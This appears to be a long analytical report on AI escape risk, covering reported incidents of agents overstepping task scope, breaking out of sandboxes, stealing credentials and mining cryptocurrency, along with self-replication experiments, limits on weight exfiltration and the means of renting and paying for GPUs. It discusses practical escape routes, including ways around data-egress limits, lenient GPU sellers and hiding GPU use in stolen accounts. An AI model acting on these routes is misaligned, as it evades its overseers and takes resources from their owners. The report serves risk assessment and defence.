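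The researchers' version of the Hugging Face attack covers only its beginning. They ran 70 agents, half of which lacked a key needed for their task, and listed a shared message board in the agents' settings. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for it, the first after about a minute. When the settings listed a read-only copy of some files instead, no agent posted. In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a mention of scoring, which may have raised the number. No agent obtained a key, and the researchers did not try to recreate the escape from the sandbox. The experiment supports OpenAI's account of how its agents began to cooperate, but provides little evidence about how they went on to break into another company.

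The researchers also added warnings to what the agents read as they worked. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, but when the warning only restated a rule, most of the harm still occurred. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 point to a similar weakness. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

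### How common and how alike the cases are

Agents from several companies have gone beyond what their operators intended, on different tasks and over many months, so what happened in July was not isolated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation firm Apollo Research, told Scientific American that this suggests a persistent problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. Many of the agents were stuck when they overstepped. Three of Anthropic's four incidents began after an agent had failed to reach or break into its target, much as OpenAI's agents had struggled with impossible tasks. But some of AISI's agents overstepped even though they could have completed the task as intended.

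The July attack is the only known case in which hundreds of agents worked together. The clear cases of agents breaking a sandbox come from OpenAI. In each of Anthropic's four incidents the agents worked alone, and the company says that Claude did not try to copy itself out in the three it disclosed in July. These cases therefore add considerable evidence that agents will misuse access they happen to get, but much less that they can escape from a well-built sandbox or survive outside it.

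Nobody can work out a general rate from these cases. AISI found out-of-scope actions in about 8% of its runs, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what each organisation counted and how easily its agents could get online. Wang and colleagues counted 13 incidents without an attacker in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, but people were also using more agents and paying more attention when agents failed.

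The disclosed cases are a biased sample. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and the victims might never have noticed. A company that has not searched its records, or has not published what it found, looks safer than one that has done both. But many of the best-documented cases come from hacking tests with safety filters switched off, where agents are more likely to overstep than in ordinary use. The published count is therefore a minimum for the number of incidents and a poor guide to how often a typical agent will overstep.

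## Whether an AI system can copy itself to other machines

In the known incidents, no agent set up a working model on somebody else's computer. In experiments, agents now do this fairly often. But the model with the highest success rate had no access to its own weights, so it installed a different, weaker model.

### Early tests

Researchers at Fudan University reported in two papers, in December 2024 and March 2025, that AI systems had copied themselves. In the second, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, the agent copied all the weights of the model it ran on, so the copy could keep working on a local network with no outside connection. The researchers contrasted this with a test from Anthropic in which a self-spreading program relies mainly on a model that stays on an AI company's servers, so the company can cut off the program's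 access to it.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, credit the Fudan papers with showing that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate from start to finish. One model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) succeeded 70% of the time. However, the Fudan researchers gave their agents access to the destination machine rather than requiring them to gain it themselves.

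In April 2025, AISI published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying out weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. With ten tries at each task, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups. The models had much the same strengths and weaknesses as Grey and Segerie described, and *RepliBench* concluded that they posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time. *SOCK*, a benchmark published in September 2025, also found significant obstacles to lasting replication, including models' difficulty keeping track of earlier information.

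AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives its latest results for 11 of the 20 *RepliBench* evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best on simplified tasks that involved getting money and computers, and worst at installing themselves and staying installed. AISI considered them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the whole sequence undetected. It also warned that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

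These figures describe models now well over a year old. *RepliBench* also scores each stage separately, so it can't show how often one agent would complete them all.

### Breaking in and installing a copy

Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, combined several of the stages in one experiment in May 2026. Each run used two isolated environments on a GPU server. One held the agent and a set of model files. The other, the target, ran a small web application with a security flaw the researchers had built in. They instructed the agent, in a single prompt, to break in, find a login, and install the model and the agent software on the target, and gave it no further help. They tracked eight milestones, from finding the web application to getting an answer from the new copy.

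The Qwen models copied their own weights, while the Claude and GPT models installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Model running the agent | Weights it installed | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
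| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 122B | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5 122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

Air and colleagues' headline rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task. This greatly changes the rate for GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time. Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability, especially for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The samples are small, so a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

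The improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months and came almost entirely from installing the model, rather than from better hacking. All three Opus models took control of the target in nearly every run that they did not refuse. But Opus 4 copied the weights in only eight runs. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32, but only six of its copies answered a request. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 runs, and 29 of its copies worked. In 2025, AISI had found that installation was one of the stages where models were weakest.

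Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to the first copy. The new copy is Qwen, which would have to make any further copies itself and succeeded 19% of the time against the same target.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one version, they had a successful copy of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model attack a new target with a different flaw. It succeeded in 9% of runs at the second machine and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce another. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts took as long, 16 attempts would take 8 to 16 hours.

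The other version was a chain across four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Canadian machine. It broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and software there, and gave the new copy the original prompt. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human involvement. The researchers then stopped the experiment, though the last copy was working and could have continued.

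This shows that such a chain is possible, but it is little evidence of how often one would succeed. If the model had succeeded a third of the time at each machine, as it did in the main experiment, it would have completed all three steps about once in 27 tries.

### Weak targets and conspicuous traffic

The targets were much easier to break into than most real servers. Each had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, such as a firewall for web traffic or software that detects intruders. Each also stored a login where the agent could find it after exploiting the flaw, which real web applications rarely do. The agents didn't have to search for targets either. The prompt gave them an address, and the researchers had set up each machine in the chain so that the same address led to the next one.

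The researchers had also made sure that every target had suitable GPUs, which only a small share of servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside a laboratory, but they did not test this.

These objections mostly concern the break-in, so they matter less for an agent that gets a machine another way, such as by renting it. Only the installation results would apply to that agent. After gaining control of the target, Opus 4.6 produced a working copy 83% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 57% of the time.

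A second objection is that somebody would notice. The larger Qwen model's files total about 119 gigabytes, and copying them produces a burst of network traffic. The agent also scans the network, starts new programs and puts a heavy load on the GPUs. Air and colleagues accept that defenders could detect all this in principle, but note that the agents used several different transfer methods and that companies working with AI move large model files all the time. They also cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, far longer than a replication takes.

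Their reply is fairly strong, because such traffic looks normal on many of the machines with suitable GPUs. But a copy with a 6% success rate would fail many times before it reproduced, and each failed attack could trigger an alarm.

### The Toronto worm

A worm is malware that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a new attack for each machine it targets. The researchers used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU, and did not train it further.

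The worm ran in a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. In 15 runs of seven days each, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws on average, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. The original program counts as generation zero, the copies it makes as generation one, and so on. The runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

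The worm often failed at individual tasks but still spread because other copies tried again. It found the right flaw in 82% of attempts but gained administrator control in only 44%. When it fell short, the model had usually picked a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. The worm also succeeded in 61% of attempts against flaws that became public after the model's training ended, because the researchers' software gave it the published descriptions. It spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network.

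The figure of 20.4 machines counts copies of the worm's software, not of the model, which did not spread in these runs. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs, so every copy of the worm used a model running on a shared pool that the researchers provided. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, copying the model worked in 69% of 32 attempts. The abstract says that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", but the researchers showed the worm spreading and the model being copied only in separate tests. They acknowledge that a worm that had to depend on the GPUs it captured might well have spread more slowly.

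The design is still relevant to escape because it needs few GPUs. Only five of the 33 machines represented ones with a GPU. In a real outbreak, the worm would install the model on GPU machines, and copies on the other machines would send requests to it. If defenders removed one GPU machine, the copies could switch to another. An escaped system could therefore use thousands of ordinary computers to reach new targets while running its model on a few machines with GPUs.

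The worm also had a lot of human help. The model kept making mistakes when installing the software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers wrote tools that packaged the worm, installed it and started the new copy. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The researchers also divided the attack into eight phases and wrote software that stopped the model from repeating failed ideas. Air and colleagues, by contrast, used general-purpose agent software and still got working copies. An agent acting on its own would have to write or find tools like the Toronto group's, but that is a smaller obstacle for a model that is already good at programming.

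Like Palisade's targets, the Toronto machines were easy to break into. Each had at least one planted flaw, all could reach one another, and none ran antivirus software. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It also says that dividing up the network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing flaws would still block the worm's routes.

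The worm rewrote its own code several times after a failed attack or installation. Guan and colleagues had expected the worm to be able to tamper with anything inside an infected machine, so they enforced its isolation with controls outside the virtual machines. They also counted infections by inspecting the machines directly, because they could not rely on the worm's own records.

### Copying without being told to

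In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread or built them to. In two studies from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, researchers gave agents a different job and watched whether they copied themselves anyway.

Zhang and colleagues placed agents on a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that companies use to manage many running copies of a program. Each agent ran as a service on the cluster, and the researchers told it to keep its workload at a healthy level without mentioning copying. When the load rose, most of the agents started more copies of themselves, which is also how a human engineer would normally handle a higher load. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 started 20 copies, exactly as many as it needed. Qwen2.5 72B started 66, and it started more than it needed in every trial.

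In the second test, an automatic process kept shutting down copies of the agent's service while the agent tried to keep the service available. Adding copies helped only briefly, because the process removed those too. The agent could get around this by setting up a separate service that the process did not touch. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 model versions, all from 2025 or earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate service in seven of ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so only twice but started 90 copies in total. Eleven of the 21 made more copies than they needed in at least some trials.

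Zhang and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that over half of the agents show "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". Both studies call setting up a separate service an "escape", but the instructions told the agent to keep the service running, and the researchers counted the "escape" as completing the task. All the copies stayed on the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted them. The closed models ran through an API, so their agents copied only a small program, not the model weights.

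Liu and colleagues' published command records look more like clumsy engineering than an escape attempt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working replacement service, detected that the old one was still shrinking and created an unnecessary second replacement. Qwen3 32B repeated a command that had already worked.

A further test added a rule against using the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in nine of ten trials without the rule and in two of ten with it. When the agent was also threatened with shutdown if it failed, it made copies in three. Zhang and colleagues take this increase as a sign that pressure to survive can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models stopped copying under the rule, but in their own results Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in every trial.

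The studies show that agents will copy themselves, even when their instructions don't mention copying, if more copies would help with their task. Some will make far too many. However, the agents had permission to manage the cluster, so the results don't show whether they would take over a machine that belonged to somebody else.

Air and colleagues cite a controlled test in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Air and colleagues also note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests by late 2025, although the models had become much more capable of it. The attempts so far seem to depend on quite specific triggers.

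### How long the weights take to move

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second would transfer it in about 2.2 hours. A 27-billion-parameter model takes up 27 gigabytes and would transfer in 3.6 minutes. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles both times, and a connection ten times as fast cuts them to a tenth.

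An ordinary data-centre connection can move even a very large model overnight. Palisade's 119-gigabyte files would take about 16 minutes at the same speed.

An AI company can change this by limiting how much data may leave the servers that hold its weights. At 10 gigabytes a day, the trillion-parameter model would take 100 days to copy out, however fast the connection was. If the company needed ten days to notice, the agent would have only a tenth of the weights, which is not a working model. The 27-billion-parameter model would take less than three days, so smaller models need tighter limits.

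Limits on how much data a server can send out are practical because a model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, sends out 40 kilobytes a second, or about 3.5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 290 days to send. But a company with a thousand such servers sends out a terabyte of text in about seven hours, so a limit on its total traffic would be far too high to protect the weights. The company would need a separate limit for each server and a way to detect many servers leaking different parts of the same file.

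A limit also works only if all the data has to pass through it. Companies need to move weights between their own data centres, and an agent that gained control of that channel could avoid the limit. An agent could also compress the weights, usually with some loss of quality. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the 100 days to 50. Limits on outgoing data therefore give a company time to react, but only if someone is monitoring the transfers.

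### Open-weight models

None of this protects a model that anyone can download. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that Qwen was available on Hugging Face and, though nobody had suggested it, downloaded the model straight to the target instead of copying the files from its own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

Installing an open-weight model is no longer a serious obstacle for an agent that already controls a suitable machine. The best models Air and colleagues tested managed it most of the time, and the newest of those dates from spring 2026. The experiments do not show whether the agent could get such a machine or whether the copy would last. Palisade's copies only had to answer a request, and the Toronto worm ran for a week with nobody trying to remove it.

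The more capable a model is, the fewer machines can generally run it. Air and colleagues think the smaller Qwen models could run on a top consumer graphics card, but the largest open-weight models need much more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, storing its weights would take 13 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, and running it would take more memory still. An agent could download Kimi K2 in a couple of hours but have no access to hardware that can run it.

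### Guarded frontier models

For the leading closed models, the hard part is getting the weights. No published experiment has tested whether such a model can take its own weights from the servers where its developer keeps them. In *RepliBench*, models copied weights only from systems with simple security. The Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's experiment started with the Qwen files on their own machine, but they would not have had their own weights there.

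The July attack is the closest thing to a real test. OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster but apparently never tried to steal the weights, so the chance of success is unknown. An agent with administrator rights could steal weights within its reach in an afternoon. Separate servers, tight limits on outgoing data and someone watching the alarms would make the theft much harder. AI companies publish too little about these defences for outsiders to tell how well protected the weights are.

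An agent that got the weights out would still have to run them. Air and colleagues think the most capable models may need specialised equipment and far more hardware than the Qwen models do. They suggest that an agent might avoid this by distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one. But distillation would take a lot of computing power, and the smaller model would probably be weaker than the original.

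A guarded model could far more easily install an open-weight model and give it instructions, much as Opus 4.6 did in the experiment. The open-weight model would then keep running even if the operator switched off the original. It would be less capable than the original, but the gap might soon be small. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did as well as GPT-5.4 and better than every Claude and GPT model released before 2026.

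## Whether it could obtain and pay for computers

The four machines in Air and colleagues' chain of copies came from three GPU rental firms, HyperStack, Spheron and JarvisLabs. The model did the copying, but people had opened the accounts and were paying the bills. An escaped system would have to open and pay for accounts itself, take over somebody else's machine, or find a person willing to help.

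### Renting a GPU

To rent a GPU, a customer opens an account, typically with an email address and perhaps a phone number, and adds a payment card or buys credit in advance. The customer then chooses a chip and a location. The provider starts a virtual machine, sends a login and charges for the time used. The provider shuts the machine down if the customer stops paying.

Cloud companies rely on the payment card for much of their identity checking, because the bank that issued it has already established who the holder is. They may also ask for documents, or compare the card with the name and location on the account. These steps are a minor nuisance for most people but harder for an AI system, which has no passport, credit history or bank account of its own. OpenAI's July agents apparently failed to open even free accounts at Hugging Face.

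Amazon, Google and Microsoft also set quotas, which cap how many machines of each type an account may run. They generally give new accounts little or no quota for powerful GPUs, so customers have to request more and may have to explain why. Quotas help ration scarce chips and limit losses from fraud. They would also delay an AI that opened a new account, though not one using an account a business had held for years.

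Smaller firms compete partly on speed. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises machines with no contract, a minimum term of one hour and a set-up time of about 90 seconds. Customers can also order by program, which would suit an AI agent. Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs* advertises a marketplace where outside owners can rent out their hardware, so the company that takes an order may not own the machine. A firm can check customers when they sign up or pay, so quick set-up doesn't prove that its checks are lax. But there are dozens of sellers, and an AI system would need only one with lax checks.

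### What the law requires of cloud companies

No general US rule requires American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. Cloud companies must still obey sanctions and export controls.

The US government has been trying to write a rule requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities since January 2021, when an executive order told the Commerce Department to propose one. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the aim was to stop hackers from misusing rented computers. The department published its proposal three years later. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report on the use of their services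 to train large AI models.

The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted but relies on a copy of the text from March 2025. VoveID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 company blog post, still describes the final rule as forthcoming and says providers would have a year to comply once it was issued.

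Business groups opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, arguing that identity checks are expensive, burden small firms most and do little to reduce abuse on a large scale. The Chamber had an interest in the outcome, since its members would have paid for the checks. Its claim about abuse has some merit for human criminals, who have long practice in using other people's identities, but less for an AI system acting alone, which has no identity of its own.

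The proposal would have been poorly suited to the problem of escape even if the department had adopted it. The identity checks applied to foreign customers, but an agent could claim to be a customer from anywhere. The reporting duty applied to training large models, which takes thousands of GPUs, while running a finished model can take as few as one.

Lawmakers have since turned to a different worry, that Chinese companies rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such rentals. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).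 The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee. The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, still listed it there in the spring.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors, who introduced it in June, were also concerned about China. Of these measures, it comes closest to being useful against an escaped AI system, because a provider that found one would want to know whom to tell and whether it could share a customer's details.

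In November the department acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many rental firms offer, scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, and a model running on 16 would use about 2% of it.

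The rule may still have a useful side effect, because data centres and chip exporters now have to investigate who owns or controls their customers, at least far enough to rule out links to the listed countries. Nvidia has reportedly gone further. It wants GPU rental firms to name their customers and say how much capacity each one needs before it allocates chips to them, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A firm that has to account for its customers will probably learn more about them. But it could know who a customer is without knowing that the customer's machine is running an unsupervised AI system.

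### A monthly budget

In mid-October, an H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory cost $2.74 an hour on an index of completed rentals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Mills's *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (2026) listed an H100 at $2.73 an hour on 8 October and an A100, an older chip, at $1.35. A round figure of $2.50 is a little below the going rate for an H100 and well above the rate for an A100.

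Air and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on one A100 and the 122-billion-parameter one on two H100s. The 13 GPUs that could just store a trillion-parameter model would leave too little room to run it well, so the budget allows 16. Over a month of 30 days, or 720 hours, the rent comes to the following:

| Model size | GPUs | At $1.35 an hour | At $2.50 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
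|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters | 1 | $972 | $1,800 | $2,542 |
| 122 billion parameters | 2 | $1,944 | $3,600 | $5,083 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | $15,552 | $28,800 | $40,666 |

The lowest prices apply only if slower GPUs are adequate and, for the largest model, if a provider has 16 of them connected closely enough to work together. Cheap marketplaces are better at supplying single GPUs than groups of 16.

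One loaded model can serve several agents at once, because a GPU can apply the same weights to many requests in parallel. Each agent also needs its own memory for the text it is working with. If each needs 5 gigabytes, the roughly 50 gigabytes left free on the 27-billion-parameter model's GPU would be enough for ten agents at $180 a month each. The trillion-parameter model would leave about 250 gigabytes free across its 16 GPUs, enough for 50 agents at $576 a month each. These estimates are rough, because the agents would slow one another down and longer tasks would need more memory.

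On these assumptions, a worker running on the large model costs about three times as much as one running on the small model, which could be good value if the large model is much more capable. The difficulty is that the minimum payment is 16 times as high. If ten agents share one GPU and the provider cancels that rental, all ten stop. Storing a spare copy of the weights, a 27-gigabyte file, costs about a dollar a month, but the copy does nothing until something starts it on another GPU.

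Prices also change quickly. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up from $2.69 a month earlier, apparently because companies that could not get newer chips rented old ones. That increase would have added about $425 to the monthly cost of each GPU. An agent that was only just breaking even would have to find that money or lose the machine, whereas a business could borrow or cut other costs.

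### Whether an agent could earn the rent

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Evaluators judge whether each agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

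This is very fast progress, and it makes an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computers much less far-fetched than it was a year ago. If a typical job paid $200, nine accepted jobs a month would cover the rent on one GPU. An agent whose work was good enough 41.3% of the time would need to attempt about 22 jobs a month, which ten agents sharing a GPU could probably do.

The other 13 clients would want their money back, and some would leave bad reviews, which would make it harder to find new clients. An agent could avoid this by submitting only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. By the same arithmetic, the trillion-parameter model would have 144 accepted jobs and about 205 disappointed clients a month.

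The index also does not measure most of what a freelancer does to get paid. In the test, the agent receives a finished brief and the files it needs, and does not have to find the client, agree on a price, respond when the client changes the request or collect the money. Freelance sites often run identity checks, which *RepliBench* found to be a serious obstacle for agents in 2025, and somebody has to own the account that receives the client's payment.

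An escaped system also might not have a model as good as Fable 5.2. Unless it had stolen guarded weights, it would be using an open-weight model. The best of those are some months behind, and a 27-billion-parameter model would probably be much further behind. Competition from stronger models would push down the prices the system could charge. This matters less in the short run, because many clients don't know how to get good work out of an AI model and will pay someone who does. But the system would be competing for that work with people who have names, references and better models.

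Running a business is a broader test than completing a project. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month. It found suppliers and dealt with customers, but it sold goods below cost, let people talk it into discounts and lost money. In a second phase later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided loss-making weeks. The customers in the first phase were largely Anthropic staff, and humans stocked the shelves, so neither phase is good evidence of how an agent would do among strangers with its survival at stake. Both phases are also old by now, and I expect current models to do better.

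A small piece of more recent evidence points the other way. During the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 could break into a security firm's database but could not get the money for a phone number, though it had no time to build up an income and had not been instructed to.

An agent with a good open-weight model could plausibly earn $1,800 in a month today if a person let it use their name and account. Without that help, I doubt it could do so reliably, and earning $28,800 by honest work seems beyond it for now. This judgement may soon be out of date, given the jump from 2.5% to 41.3%.

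### The ROME mining case

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, contains the best-known report of an agent that took, or appeared to take, resources for itself. The paper is mainly about how the team built ROME, a model for software work and other tasks with many steps, and it describes this unexpected discovery in a short passage on safety.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from a research team's training servers. The traffic included attempts to probe the internal network, and some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for new coins. The researchers at first suspected a wrongly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs, at no regular time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found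 that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that produced the traffic.

The agent had diverted GPUs from training to mining cryptocurrency. In the case the researchers found most striking, it had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an unknown outside address. Such a tunnel is a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer reach back in. The researchers write that the task prompts asked for neither action and that the tasks required neither. They then collected examples of unsafe behaviour, built tests that tempted agents to misbehave, and trained the model on safe ways of doing the same tasks.

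If this is right, an agent obtained computing power for a purpose nobody had assigned it. The passage omits the commands, the amount of money and the number of runs affected. It also doesn't identify whose digital wallet would have received the coins, which matters because the agent earns nothing by mining into a stranger's wallet.

It is not clear that the agent was ROME. The researchers attribute the episode to reinforcement learning, but they describe it in a section on preparing training data and say it arose while they were generating examples of agents at work. They used several models to generate such examples, and elsewhere they name Claude and a large Qwen model among ROME's teacher models, so one of those could have been responsible.

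An outsider could have been responsible too. Trend Micro's *Groups Target Alibaba ECS Instances for Cryptojacking* describes criminals mining cryptocurrency on hijacked Alibaba Cloud machines. An ordinary break-in is less likely here because the traffic matched the agent's actions, and an intruder would have had no reason to start and stop mining when the agent did. But the agent could have been following instructions hidden in the material it was reading. The team had drawn tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that followed instructions in a malicious file from one of them would have left much the same trail. An employee could also have planted the mining code.

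The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training. Readers who worry about escape take this to mean that the agent sought money because money helps with almost any task, but the mining could equally have been an unplanned by-product of trial and error. The paper does not explain how mining could have raised the agent's score. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that neither Alibaba nor the research team immediately responded to its questions.

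I think the most likely explanation is that an agent did run mining software. The team had the logs and little to gain from the story, which it reported in the middle of a long technical paper. The evidence that the agent was trying to get money is much weaker.

Mining cryptocurrency is a poor way to pay for rented computers. If a GPU could reliably earn more by mining than its owner gets for renting it out, the owner would mine with it, so mining makes sense only on hardware that somebody else is paying for. An agent that already had such hardware and wanted to keep going would do better to run a model on it. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) gives ROME's size as 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, but the researchers do not report that the agent tried to copy itself.

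### Money and accounts that belong to somebody else

An agent that takes over a cloud customer's account gets an identity that the provider has already checked, a working means of payment and perhaps a generous quota. The cloud passwords that OpenAI's agents stole in July might have given them such access. The cost of running a small model would be easy to overlook in a large account. If a company spends $1 million a month on cloud computing, one extra GPU at $1,800 adds less than 0.2% to the bill. Sixteen would add almost 3%, which somebody is more likely to question. A GPU would also stand out in the account of a business that had never rented one. Access lasts only until the owner notices, so an agent relying on this method would need a supply of stolen accounts.

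People are also giving agents permission to spend. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can make purchases through the accounts their users connect, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). They have been available since December to subscribers paying $20 a month. A user who connected an account with a cloud company would give the agent most of what it needs to rent a GPU. The agent would not have to deceive the provider, because the user is a real customer. Card limits and spending alerts are the main protection against this.

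Cryptocurrency can be held and spent without a bank. Axios describes it as a way for agents to enter the economy by exchanging funds and setting up businesses. Any program can create a wallet without showing identification, but the wallet starts out empty, and its contents can be spent only with sellers who accept them. The same Axios article mentions an agent built by Dan Botero, an engineer at the software company Anon, that decided without prompting to look for a job. This doesn't show that an agent could get paid for a job, but it suggests that one may try to earn money without being asked.

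One willing person could solve all of these problems for an agent by opening the account, passing the checks and paying the first bill. A hobbyist could afford the bill for a small model. Some people might do it for a share of the earnings, and others out of curiosity, sympathy for the AI system or a wish to cause trouble.

An AI system has already attracted a large donation from a stranger by being entertaining. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot that posted on social media and had been asking for funds. At $2.50 an hour, that would rent one GPU for more than two years. However, the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of its wallet, so the money went to a supervised project, not an escaped system.

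As with a published model, the system would then have a new operator, because the sponsor could switch it off by closing the account. It would be out of anyone's control only if the sponsor refused to act, did not understand what the account was running, or had helped it get established elsewhere. The last possibility is the most worrying, because a sponsor who changed their mind could no longer stop the system.

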